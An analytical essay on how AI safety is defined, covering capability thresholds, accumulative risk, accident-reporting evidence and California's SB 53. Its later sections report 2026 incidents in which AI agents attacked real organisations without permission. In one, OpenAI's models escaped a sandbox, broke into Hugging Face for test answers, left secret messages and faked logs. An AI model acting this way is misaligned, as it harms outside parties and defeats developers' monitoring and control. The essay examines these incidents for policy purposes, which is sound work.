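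OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra succeeded much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then had it attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It broke out of the browser's protective barrier when the browser opened a file, and it went from an ordinary user's rights to full control of the operating system. On September 1, OpenAI rated Astra Critical, making it the first model to receive that rating.

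This is strong evidence that Astra is dangerous in the wrong hands, and OpenAI was right not to wait for more. But people still had to decide that success against these targets amounted to "many" critical systems. The results also don't include an estimate of how likely the model is to contribute to thousands of deaths, the harm the framework is about. To estimate that likelihood from a successful attack on a browser, OpenAI has to make further assumptions about who would use the model, what they would attack and how well the defenders would respond.

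In April 2025 the company wrote that it would probably update the framework again before any model reached a Critical level. When it announced in August 2026 that it could not rule out that level for Astra, it had not finished the rewrite.

Anthropic has had similar trouble with a threshold for AI that does AI research. In February 2026 it decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force. But Anthropic (2026) admits that it was becoming harder to confidently rule out a crossing, and that doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like". To avoid relying on those assessments alone, the company published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work. It had promised such a report for every later model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5.

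Anthropic has since replaced that threshold with one that looks more exact. A model can cross the new one if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The company also counts the threshold as crossed if AI progress doubles in speed and the automation of research is plausibly a substantial cause. Readers of the first wording could not tell whether it meant twice the progress or twice the productivity of each researcher, so Anthropic clarified that it meant progress and gave an example:

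normal progress in one year = 3 × 3 = 9

doubled progress in one year = 9 × 9 = 81

The first line combines a threefold increase in computing power with a threefold improvement in the efficiency of the methods. At double speed, one year brings two normal years of progress, so the gains multiply to 81 rather than adding up to 18.

The arithmetic is clear, but the baseline is hard to estimate. Anthropic has to compare current progress with the rate it would expect if AI did not contribute significantly to the research, and it can no longer observe that rate because AI does much of the company's work. It also has to separate the effect of automation from that of extra staff and computing power. Two careful assessors could agree on every benchmark score and still disagree about whether the model had crossed the threshold.

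## The argument that large and small harms should be studied together

Laws, institutes and companies that limit safety to severe harms rely on other people to deal with the lesser ones separately. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that this separation is a mistake in research. They want people who study biased hiring tools and people who study engineered pandemics to belong to one field, with the same conferences and funders.

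### Two conceptions of the field

Harding and Kirk-Giannini call their broad definition the Safety Conception. Under it, a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from developing and deploying AI, whatever the size of those harms. Under the rival Catastrophic Conception, the field deals only or mainly with catastrophic harms from future systems.

They think many researchers would accept the broad definition if asked, but work as if the narrow one were true. Part of their evidence is the Wikipedia article on AI safety, which begins with a broad definition and then adds that the field is "particularly concerned with existential risks". That wording emphasizes existential risks more than it excludes other harms.

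The Safety Conception has limits too, because it leaves out work that does not aim to reduce harm. For example, a philosopher may ask whether a government has the right to let a machine decide welfare claims, or what justice requires for people whom AI has already harmed. Harding and Kirk-Giannini place much of this work outside AI safety, along with research on how AI could help people flourish.

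They also reject Critch's solution of giving the narrow field its own name, "existential safety". Their argument applies to any separate discipline for existential risk, whatever its name. They think a discipline's boundaries affect whose work researchers read, whom they work with, and which experts politicians invite to speak.

### Hate speech and bomb-making instructions

Their method is "conceptual engineering", which means asking which concept would be most useful to have, instead of only describing how people use a word. They want a definition of AI safety to explain what unites the field's typical research and to help reduce harm from AI.

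Typical AI safety research ranges from philosophical arguments about whether intelligent machines would seek power to software that flags unusual inputs. Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that the aim of preventing harm unites this work. They argue that a concern with catastrophe does not unite it, because most technical work uses existing models and has no deep connection to harms of any particular size. For example, a method for making a model resist hostile users can protect against harms as small as insults or as large as nerve gas attacks.

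The best example for this argument is that language models produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because their training data contained both. Someone who studied only the bomb-making instructions could miss this common cause and a common remedy, since one team could filter both kinds of text out of the training data.

Large and small harms can have a common cause and still be different problems. A filter that stopped 99% of hate speech would spare users most of the abuse, but one that removed 99% of bomb-making instructions might achieve very little, because a bomber needs only one good set. The two kinds of harm may also change differently as models improve, as the results from Ren and colleagues suggest for stereotyping and knowledge of biological weapons. The teams working on them have good reason to share their filtering tools, but they need different standards for success.

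Harding and Kirk-Giannini also object that the Catastrophic Conception rewards researchers for how they frame their work. Two papers could report similar experiments, and only the one that mentioned future systems would count as safety research. This is a fair criticism, and the Future of Life Institute's treatment of lesser harms has the same weakness. But the Safety Conception also depends on researchers' aims. If one team makes a model more reliable to protect patients and another does identical work to win a contract, only the first is doing safety research. The problem is smaller for the Safety Conception, because it is much easier to connect a project to some harm than to human extinction.

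### A comparison with a built-in winner

Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that the broad definition reduces more harm by imagining three research communities. In the "Safe Scenario", the community ranks projects by how much they can be expected to reduce harm from AI, and governments choose which experts to consult by how much those experts know about reducing it. In the "Catastrophic Scenario", only the prevention of future catastrophes counts. In the "Engineering Scenario", the community considers any harm, but recognizes only engineering methods and the expertise of engineers. Harding and Kirk-Giannini conclude that the Safe Scenario would probably reduce the most harm, because the communities in the other two automatically give useful projects a lower priority.

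The comparison could hardly have come out any other way:

most harm prevented, choosing from all projects ≥ most harm prevented, choosing only from catastrophe projects

Anyone who chooses perfectly from a list of projects does at least as well as someone who chooses from only part of it. This is true whatever the projects are, so it doesn't depend on any fact about AI. The same reasoning would favour merging AI safety with malaria prevention and road repair, and ranking all their projects together.

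Their more substantial argument is that a broad field could be better even at preventing catastrophes. They find it plausible that people with broader expertise would have new ideas about the whole range of risks. But this is a prediction about how researchers work, and they give no evidence for it from actual institutions.

Real institutions also can't see a project's merit directly. Suppose an institute can afford only one of two projects. A fraud filter would prevent 1,000 frauds of $2,000 each year, saving $2 million annually, and the institute could check the result. A security project would reduce the yearly chance of a $50 billion disaster by somewhere between 0.0001 and 0.01 percentage points. Its expected saving is between $50,000 and $5 million a year, so an honest director could put either project first.

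When merit is this uncertain, institutions tend to rely on things they can judge more easily. OpenAI, for example, moved nuclear weapons off its main list partly because the risk was hard to measure. But that list was already narrow, so a narrow definition does not solve the problem.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that technical work on existing systems is much easier to do and to assess. They mean this as a point in favour of the broad field, but it could also skew funding. If every project competed for the same grants, reviewers might prefer measurable work on today's harms even when work on a future catastrophe deserved the money more.

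They reply to the worry that catastrophes would get too little attention. In the Safe Scenario, they say, work on catastrophes would come first only if it had more merit. They suspect that it will not, but they give no estimate. Their reply is correct for a community that ranks projects well, but it does not reassure someone who expects real committees to rank them badly. That person could accept the broad definition and still want a protected budget for catastrophes.

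### Would specialists do better?

Harding and Kirk-Giannini want research on social and catastrophic harms to appear in the same venues. They think researchers who study toxic language should follow work on the inner mechanisms of models, and those who study deception by AI should learn from research on misinformation. They also think AI companies should not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams.

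Sharing a conference takes little effort, but keeping up with another specialty takes time. If each of a laboratory's 20 researchers spends a tenth of the week following the other half of the field, the laboratory loses the equivalent of two full-time researchers. The remaining research time, equivalent to 18 researchers, must become about 11% more productive to make up for the loss (20 ÷ 18 ≈ 1.11).

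That gain is believable for two groups that both study the inside of language models, but less so for a virologist and an expert on lending law. Doctors also share a single aim, but nobody expects an eye surgeon to keep up with kidney research. Without a comparison of merged and separate teams, the argument supports bringing people together where they use the same methods, but gives much weaker support to merging teams everywhere.

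Specialists can also meet to compare methods without merging their fields. Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024) describes a two-day event in November 2023 that brought AI safety researchers together with researchers on fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh (2024) argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* that lesser harms could build up into an existential catastrophe. If they could, the case for studying all harms together would be much stronger.

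She calls the usual picture of existential risk "decisive" because in it one abrupt event, normally caused by a superintelligent machine, ends humanity or ruins its future. In a well-known thought experiment, a machine with the goal of making paperclips kills everyone, because people might switch it off and because their bodies contain useful material.

Accumulative risk builds more slowly, as many smaller disruptions weaken economies, governments and public trust until a further shock causes a collapse from which civilisation can't recover. Kasirzadeh compares this with climate change, in which greenhouse gas emissions that each seem minor add up to a significant total.

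Her main scenario is set in 2040. By then, four kinds of damage have built up alongside one another:

- Fake media and personal propaganda have made reasonable public debate nearly impossible.
- Criminals have broken into household devices such as fridges and mirrors, and use networks of them to attack power and communication systems.
- Governments watch people with AI, so people censor themselves and trust institutions less.
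- Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and rival blocs have split the world economy.

Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts bring down financial markets that were already unstable, and riots follow. Years of disinformation have left people too divided to restore order, while AI systems in hospitals and communication networks begin to fail. Governments are too busy at home to coordinate a response, regional conflicts grow into wars, and the collapse may become permanent.

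The idea of a slow existential catastrophe is older than this scenario. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and colleagues, notes that the philosopher Nick Bostrom described one in 2002, in which evolution erodes humanity's potential or its core values. Kasirzadeh's contribution is to connect such a catastrophe with harms that researchers already study, such as deepfakes and surveillance. Kulveit and colleagues propose another slow route that requires no single disaster, in which AI takes over so much of the economy, culture and government that people lose their influence over all three.

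### Why a single-event threshold misses the damage

California's definition of catastrophic risk could well cover the attack on the power grids if a frontier model carried it out without meaningful human supervision. It would not cover most of the earlier damage, which came from separate frauds, fake videos and lost jobs. If the last shock were a severe storm instead of a cyberattack, perhaps no AI incident in the story would be large enough to meet the definition.

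A simple model shows how this can happen. Let R be a society's resilience, meaning the largest shock it can survive. Each year, AI incidents remove an amount D, and repairs and reforms restore an amount r. If both stay constant, and damage exceeds repair, resilience after t years is:

R(t) = R(0) − t × (D − r)

Suppose resilience starts at 100. Every year there are 1,000 incidents that each remove 0.01, so the yearly damage D is 10, and society repairs 6. Resilience falls by 4 a year and reaches 40 after 15 years. A shock of size 50, which the society could have survived at the start, now destroys it.

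A threshold of 5 per incident would exclude all 15,000 incidents, and so would a threshold of 1, because each incident is only a hundredth of that size. As with the million frauds, only a rule that added incidents together would show the damage, and here someone would also have to measure the repairs.

A defender of the catastrophe-only definition could answer that the sensible plan is still to stop the cyberattack. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, that would have prevented the collapse, at least for a while. But the weakened society would remain vulnerable to other large shocks, including ones unrelated to AI, and nobody can prevent all of them.

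### The missing repairs

The model shows no decline if r is as large as D. The strongest objection to Kasirzadeh concerns these repairs. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) complains that the scenarios of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues contain only feedback that makes matters worse, and that the people in them slide towards disaster without organising to stop it.

History makes this look unlikely. Jedlička gives the example of the Luddites, English textile workers who broke power looms in 1811 and 1812. In 2023, the screenwriters' union demanded protection from AI. Jedlička also expects societies to respond differently from one another. The European Union protects workers more strongly than the United States does and might absorb job losses better, so a uniform worldwide decline is less plausible than one that varies by region.

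The objection is somewhat overstated. Kasirzadeh's diagram of accumulating risk includes temporary recoveries, and she describes citizens who resist surveillance and governments that respond with more of it. But she doesn't explain why the recoveries would keep falling short. Her scenario requires D to stay above r for many years, and she doesn't estimate either.

Resistance could also add to the damage. Jedlička concedes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, and imagines a future conflict between people whose livelihoods depend on AI and people displaced by it. Such a conflict could lead to good labour laws or to civil war. The objection therefore makes Kasirzadeh's particular path seem less likely, but it does not show that the long-term danger is small.

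Kasirzadeh replies to two other objections, one of which is that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. She answers that today's world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is evidence that trouble spreads quickly, but it is poor evidence for permanent collapse, because the same connected world developed vaccines within a year and recovered.

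The other objection is that nobody could track so many interacting causes. Kasirzadeh calls the complexity an advantage, since a complex account is closer to how the world works and encourages more careful monitoring. But a realistic theory can still be very hard to test.

### What would show that harms are accumulating

In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) explain why the evidence is hard to get. They use "accumulative" more broadly than Kasirzadeh, for harms that develop through repeated use of AI whether or not they end in catastrophe. In one of their examples, someone keeps asking a chatbot whether a quarrel proves that other people can't be trusted. A reviewer who checked the chatbot's sympathetic answers one at a time would find nothing wrong with them, but after many conversations the person may find it harder to consider any other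 explanation.

The cause is also hard to identify. If heavy users of chatbots are lonely, the chatbots may have isolated them, or lonely people may use chatbots more. Averages can hide the harm too. Li and colleagues cite a study of adolescents in which social media use was associated with better moods for some and worse moods for others.

They recommend measuring people before they start using a chatbot, repeatedly while they use it, and after they stop. Researchers should also vary one feature at a time, such as whether the chatbot remembers earlier conversations.

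The few results they report are mixed. In a four-week experiment by Fang and colleagues, the assigned type of chatbot and conversation had no significant effect on the outcomes measured. People who used the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but they chose how much to use it, so the extra use may not have been the cause. Ibrahim and colleagues found that three weeks of conversations with a flattering chatbot affected how people sought advice and how satisfied they were with real-world social contact. Another study found that AI companions briefly reduced loneliness.

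These studies lasted weeks and measured individuals. Supporting Kasirzadeh's hypothesis would require evidence from whole societies, over years, that one kind of harm makes another worse. For example, researchers could check whether people in towns with many voice-cloning scams later ignore genuine warnings from their banks, and so lose more money in the next cyberattack.

Recovery times would also be useful evidence. Kasirzadeh cites work by the ecologist Marten Scheffer and colleagues on early signs of sudden change in complex systems. One sign is that a system near its limit recovers more slowly from small shocks. The hypothesis would gain support if hospitals and payment systems took longer each year to recover from similar failures, and if the delay were greatest where AI had done the most damage. Recovery that stayed quick while AI use multiplied would count against it.

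Kasirzadeh also wants computer simulations of how the harms interact. The simulations could show which assumptions lead to collapse, but researchers would still need records of real incidents to test those assumptions. This need is a strong practical reason not to ignore lesser harms, even if collapse is unlikely, because nobody can estimate the total damage from records that leave most of it out.

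### Adding psychological harm

Some safety engineers want to expand the definition of safety less than Harding and Kirk-Giannini do. Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues (2025), in *Risk of What?*, would add psychological harm to the traditional list of physical harm to people, property and the environment. They would leave "systemic" harms, such as discrimination and damage to democracy, to the wider subject of ethical AI.

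Social media provides their main precedent. Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 defines harm as "physical or psychological", and Australia passed a ban on social media for children under 16 in 2024. Fearnley and colleagues think AI needs a similar change, and describe three ways it can hurt people's minds:

- It can produce toxic content. A campaign group found that chatbots promoted eating disorders in response to 23% of its test prompts.
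- It can manipulate people. A mother sued the company Character.ai in 2024, alleging that its chatbot contributed to her 14-year-old son's suicide. The company denied the allegations.
- It can exhaust people at work. If an automated assistant handles a clinic's easy patients, the staff see only difficult cases and may burn out sooner.

They define psychological harm as emotional or mental suffering or distress, which includes passing frustration or sadness as well as serious illness. But they judge whether a system is safe by the engineering test of acceptable risk, so an assessor can record that a chatbot sometimes annoys people and still approve it.

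They illustrate the assessment with a "bow-tie" diagram. The unwanted event, such as a chatbot producing abuse, goes in the middle. Its causes go on the left, along with measures to prevent it, such as testing the chatbot with hostile prompts. The consequences go on the right, along with measures to limit them, such as a cap on how much someone can use the chatbot.

Their reasons for excluding systemic harms also apply to psychological ones. They say that systemic harms are indirect, develop slowly, and depend on politics, culture and the economy, but the same is true of much depression. Fearnley and Habli, two of the same authors, later acknowledged that laws and regulations don't define psychological harm, which makes it very hard to determine which risks cause it.

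Discrimination is often easier to measure than distress, even though Fearnley and colleagues can point to questionnaires and large collections of mental health data. A lender can compare how often its model rejects equally qualified applicants from different ethnic groups, without asking anyone how they feel. Fearnley and colleagues' argument works better for the slow weakening of democracy, which no test of a single model is likely to detect.

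Separating the two kinds of harm also produces odd results. Fearnley and colleagues reasonably suppose that people suffer psychologically when a faulty AI system denies them care or leads to a wrongful arrest. By that reasoning, a rejected borrower's distress counts as a safety problem even though the discrimination that caused it does not. A borrower who never finds out about the discrimination may feel little distress, so a lender could make its model look safer by hiding the discrimination.

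### Who sets the terms

In their *Science* editorial *AI safety on whose terms?*, Lazar and Nelson (2023) asked who gets to decide which harms belong to AI safety. They observed that large AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harms from existing systems. The British government had just put £100 million into a new AI taskforce. Lazar and Nelson thought that the technical agenda guiding such decisions was inadequate, and that only a "sociotechnical" approach could limit the dangers of advanced AI.

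A sociotechnical approach studies a system together with the people and institutions around it. Suppose a welfare office uses a model to detect fraud. Engineers can measure how often it wrongly accuses someone, but claimants may know that an appeal takes six months and that nobody answers the telephone, so a family can lose its home after a wrong accusation. If only engineers write the list of harms, they may leave out the delay.

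Lazar and Nelson also argued that companies and governments can use unchecked technology to gain power and profit at the expense of human rights, social justice and democracy, and that making AI safe includes protecting those values. Wang (2024) notes in *Contesting AI Safety* that the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights had already treated discrimination and bias as matters of safety.

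It is harder to say how a wider group would make decisions. Stanford's McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society, which helped to host the 2023 workshop, says that much work on AI safety leaves out community advocacy groups, but that their precise role remains an open question. Inviting more people improves the list of harms without ranking them. A claimants' group, for example, can explain the harm a wrong accusation does, but can't easily say whether the next £1 million should go to appeals or to testing whether AI models help people make nerve gas.

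In a November 2023 speech, Vice President Kamala Harris said that AI safety must address "the full spectrum of AI risk", including threats to individuals and communities. Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, also wants governments to take current harms seriously, but objects that even this broad speech tied policy firmly to the goal of "safe AI".

People pursuing that goal can take for granted that someone will use the AI. Once an office treats unfair accusations as a safety problem, the obvious remedy is a more accurate model, and the office may never consider doing without one. Harding and Kirk-Giannini accept that questions about power and legitimacy aren't naturally described in terms of harm. Even if the welfare office's model became equally accurate for every ethnic group, claimants could still object to having a machine judge them. They would need a say in whether the office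 uses the model at all, which they don't get just because more harms count as safety problems.

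## Whether minor incidents give warning of disasters

Someone who cares only about preventing catastrophes may still need records of smaller events, because some of them are early signs of a catastrophe. A small gas leak in a factory can have the same cause as an explosion, such as a corroded pipe. A worker's fall on the stairs may do more harm than the leak, but engineers learn nothing about the pipe from it.

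Probability theory gives a way to measure how strong a warning is:

new odds of a hidden fault = old odds × P(event if the fault exists) ÷ P(event if it does not)

Suppose engineers think there is a 10% chance that a pipe is badly corroded, or odds of 1 to 9. The pipe has an 80% chance of leaking within the year if it is corroded and a 20% chance if it is sound. If it leaks, the odds that it is corroded rise to 4 to 9, or a chance of about 31%. A fall on the stairs is equally likely whether or not the pipe is corroded, so the estimate stays at 10% however many people fall.

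This formula does not include how much damage the event did. A leak that hurts nobody can be as strong a warning as one that burns somebody, so a severity threshold can discard the strongest evidence along with the weakest.

### Heinrich's ratio

The best-known claim about small and large accidents comes from Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company. In his 1931 book *Industrial Accident Prevention*, he estimated that out of 330 similar accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. Safety managers often draw this as a triangle with the major injury at the top. Many concluded that a company could prevent deaths by reducing the small accidents at the bottom.

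Heinrich counted as a "major injury" any case that an employer reported to an insurer or to the state's compensation authority, so a broken finger could qualify. His ratio was not an estimate of how many small accidents come before an explosion.

The safety engineer Fred Manuele reviewed Heinrich's work in 2011 and could not find the records behind the figures. He also noticed that the wording changed between editions. A later edition limited the ratio to accidents of the same kind involving the same person. If one worker falls off the same ladder 330 times, which fall breaks a bone may well be a matter of luck, but that is no reason to expect a fixed ratio in a mixture of falls, burns and explosions.

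In 1969 Frank Bird, who also worked for an insurer, studied about 1.75 million accident reports from 297 companies. For each serious injury he found 10 minor injuries and 30 accidents that damaged property, and he estimated 600 near misses based on interviews. Bird's figures support the idea that small accidents are more common than large ones, but they don't show that reducing the small ones will reduce the large ones.

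A fall in minor incidents might not mean that a disaster is less likely. Suppose a plant has 100 minor accidents a year, of which 90 are slips and 10 are gas leaks. The managers put down better flooring, which halves the slips. The total falls to 55, but there are still 10 leaks, and only the leaks could have led to an explosion. The managers may think the plant is 45% safer because the total fell.

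Later researchers compared the causes of accidents, which is a better test. In 2004 Linda Wright and Tjerk van der Schaaf sorted events on British railways into near misses, damage, and injuries or deaths. Of 21 types of cause, only three made up significantly different shares of the three groups. This moderately supports learning from near misses, although such a study can miss real differences if it has too few cases. In 2015 Linda Bellamy analysed about 23,000 serious workplace accidents in the Netherlands. She found that the less severe accidents could help explain the more severe ones, but only within the same type of hazard, such as falls from ladders.

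Antti Saloniemi and Hanna Oksanen found, however, that death rates in the Finnish construction industry tended to be lower when the rate of nonfatal accidents was higher. One possible explanation is that firms that report minor accidents honestly also do more to prevent serious ones, in which case a low count of minor accidents can be a bad sign.

### The explosion at Texas City

BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, is a strong counterexample to an argument that supporters of the accident triangle could still make: that careless managers neglect both the stairs and the pipes, so any kind of accident is a sign of trouble.

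On March 23, 2005, workers at BP's Texas City refinery were restarting a tower that processed flammable liquid. They overfilled it, and faulty instruments didn't show how high the level had risen. The liquid overflowed into a drum and erupted from its open stack. The vapour caught fire, and the explosions killed 15 people and injured 180.

The refinery had recorded its lowest-ever injury rate in 2004, although three workers died there that year. Contractors working near the tower had just come back from a lunch celebrating a month without an injury serious enough to keep anyone off work.

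BP then set up an independent panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state, to examine safety at its five American refineries. The Baker panel reported in January 2007 that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for good "process safety", which means preventing fires, explosions and toxic releases. The panel thought these rates had given BP a "false sense of confidence". The mistake is easy to make because a refinery can go for years without an explosion while people slip and strain their backs every month, so the injury rate mostly measures slips and strains.

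But the same refinery also had small events that gave good warning of the explosion. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigated it, found eight serious releases from the same stack between 1994 and 2004. Two led to fires, and the other six produced vapour clouds near the ground that could have exploded if ignited. Most of the tower's recent startups had also involved abnormally high pressures or liquid levels, and the refinery had not investigated them as near misses.

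BP had plenty of data on small events, but its managers paid most attention to the wrong ones, such as sprained ankles. A casualty threshold would not have helped them. Excluding the sprained ankles would have done no harm, but the threshold would also have excluded the vapour clouds, because they had hurt nobody.

Aviation has an even clearer case. In December 1974, the crew of a TWA airliner misunderstood an instruction for approaching an airport near Washington and flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of instruction and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. The US government then created a confidential system for reporting near misses, which NASA runs so that pilots don't have to report their mistakes to the agency that can punish them.

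### Harmless incidents with a worrying cause

In 2026 several AI models did things that caused little damage but resembled the early steps of a loss of control. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes one such case at the UK AI Security Institute. On July 28, the institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers during a routine test of hacking ability. AI agents had taken action against real people and organisations without permission. The institute had given the agents open internet access and disabled some of their safety filters to find out what criminals might be able to do with them.

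Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that the institute identified 19 instances, involving Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious, an agent tried to put malicious code into an open-source project. The institute knew of no real-world harm, but still treated the matter as a serious security incident.

The artificial setting may limit how much such an accident can reveal. According to Cyber Daily, the institute had set up the tasks incorrectly, leaving them with no apparent solution, which pushed the models towards more extreme methods. The testers had also wrongly assumed that they didn't need to tell the models to leave real people alone.

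Both excuses are also reasons to treat the incident as a warning, because people will keep accidentally giving AI agents impossible tasks and forgetting to forbid things that seem obviously wrong. AISI had believed that a model's training might make it unnecessary to forbid such things explicitly. The incident showed otherwise and did almost no harm. In October, AISI published a follow-up on why Mythos 5 had attempted the attack and on the broader lessons.

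The San Francisco news site Mission Local reports similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta, in which AI systems gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' production systems, the computers that run their live services. In September, Anthropic judged Claude's conduct in a set of its cybersecurity incidents "misaligned" but narrow. Claude had kept trying to solve the exercises it was given, had not coordinated with other agents, and had never tried to hide evidence of what it did. In some cases it had tried to stop the task. The company thought such behaviour was unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack. But when Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer to Mythos 5 that it was not in a simulation, the model still took offensive actions, while acknowledging that real harm was more likely. Confusion about whether the target was real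 therefore does not fully explain the conduct.

A disaster involving loss of control would probably require a model that ignores limits, is able to do great damage, and has the opportunity. The 2026 incidents are direct evidence that models can ignore limits. They are much weaker evidence that models have lasting aims of their own, since the models involved seem to have been trying to finish a task. Serious harm would still matter even if the model that caused it was only trying to finish a task.

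A criminal who uses AI to clone a woman's voice and cheat her father out of £500 causes a greater loss than anyone is known to have suffered in the British test. But the AI does what its user asks, so the crime is not evidence that the model would escape human control. If such scams doubled next year, the most likely reasons would be cheaper software and more criminals. Someone worried about accumulative risk might still care about the scams, since many frauds could weaken trust in banks, but they would then be part of the damage rather than a warning of a different event.

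Even fraud can sometimes be a warning, so an investigator can't tell which incidents are useful by subject alone. If the criminal got past the model's safeguards with a trick that also works on requests for help with a virus, the £500 fraud and a possible pandemic would have a common cause, and the developer should want to know the same day.

### What companies must report in California

California's SB 53 has a separate system for events that have already happened. Its definition of catastrophic risk requires the possibility of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, but some smaller events count as a "critical safety incident", which a developer must report to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The enacted text in AGORA gives four kinds:

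- someone accesses, changes or steals a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

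Only the last of these can happen without anyone being harmed. It sensibly excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it, because otherwise a company would have to report every time such a test succeeded.

The developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents. Reporting is optional for developers of models below the law's computing threshold.

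The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the amendments that narrowed SB 53 in the summer of 2025 also limited some kinds of reportable incident to "those that actually result in harm". Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening of the law to lobbying by the technology industry. The amendments excluded near misses from those kinds of incident. If thieves copy a model's weights and nobody has been hurt yet, the theft alone is no longer reportable, although that is the best time for the state to hear about it.

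SB 53 would not seem to cover the British test incident, because nobody is known to have been injured and the most serious conduct targeted outsiders, not the model's developer. According to Mission Local, the law did not cover the incidents at Anthropic and Meta either. The Anthropic incident might have counted if Claude had deceived the company to get around its controls, but Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence.

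The hardest case is the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that OpenAI was testing the models' hacking ability in a closed environment when the models got out and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions and shut down the intrusion before OpenAI had linked it to the test.

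At a hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Mission Local quotes a spokesperson for the office as saying that SB 53 is not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is true, but the attack was not a routine incident such as a stolen password.

The law excludes deception only if it occurs in an evaluation designed to elicit it. KQED describes the exclusion more broadly, saying that it expressly covers the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking. Mission Local describes an independent report, published in late August, which found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Faking a log looks very much like deceiving a developer to get around its monitoring.

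Snow spoke before that report came out. Given the later evidence, one can reasonably argue that OpenAI did have to report the attack, though this depends on what "materially increased" means. The office of Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, says it is unclear whether this or any other incident of the past year met the threshold.

The state has not published how many reports it has received. From January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly summary with anonymised totals, but the individual reports are exempt from California's public records law. A total of zero could mean that nothing dangerous happened, that companies read the definition narrowly, or that they broke the law. Companies have voluntarily disclosed dozens of loss-of-control incidents, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026).

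### Proposals to collect more warnings

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, treats SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws. It recommends that California ensure the government receives "sufficient information on serious incidents". It says that how the state sorts incident reports is one of the early choices that will shape how it manages risk for years. It predicts that incidents in which models exploit unknown software flaws or enter databases without permission will become more frequent and more consequential.

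If "serious" means serious harm, the state will learn of disasters but not of the lesser incidents that give warning of them. The examples in the Carnegie report suggest a wider meaning, since a model can enter a database without injuring anybody.

Asking for every near miss could bring officials a great many reports, but a first reading may be manageable. If the state received 10,000 reports a year and an official spent ten minutes on each, the work would take about 1,700 hours, or roughly one person's working year. Investigating the worrying ones would take much longer and require people who understand the models, but the state can't choose which ones to investigate if it never receives them.

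Vague wording is harder to fix. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) compares the phrase "critical safety incident" with a 2022 US law on reporting cyberattacks, which still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years later. The EU has a similar problem. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says that OpenAI did not report one incident from May 2026 and has not said whether it reported a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. LawAI thinks uncertainty about what the duty to report covers may be part of the reason.

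In *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the governor's office recommended in November that California expand incident reporting. In December Bauer-Kahan introduced Assembly Bill 1, which would lower the threshold for catastrophic risk from 50 deaths or serious injuries to one and require companies to disclose loss-of-control incidents. The disclosure rule would provide more early warnings than the lower threshold would, because an incident with no victims meets neither threshold.

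The OECD's 2024 definitions avoid this difficulty by giving near misses their own category. An "AI incident" involves actual harm, and a "serious AI incident" involves a death or comparably grave harm. An "AI hazard" is an event that could plausibly have led to an incident, and a "serious AI hazard" is one that could plausibly have led to a serious incident. Engineers would call the corroded pipe itself a hazard, but the OECD uses the word only for events.

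The table applies both systems to the events above and to an invented one in which a developer loses control of a frontier model and the model breaks a worker's arm.

| Event | Evidence about loss of control? | Reportable under SB 53? | OECD category |
|---|---|---|---|
| British test incident | Yes | Probably not | Hazard, arguably serious |
| Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents | Yes, but narrow in scope | Apparently not | Incidents if they did harm, otherwise hazards |
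| Attack on Hugging Face | Yes | Disputed | Incident |
| Uncontrolled model breaks an arm | Yes | Yes | Incident |
| Voice-cloning fraud of £500 | Very little | No | Incident |

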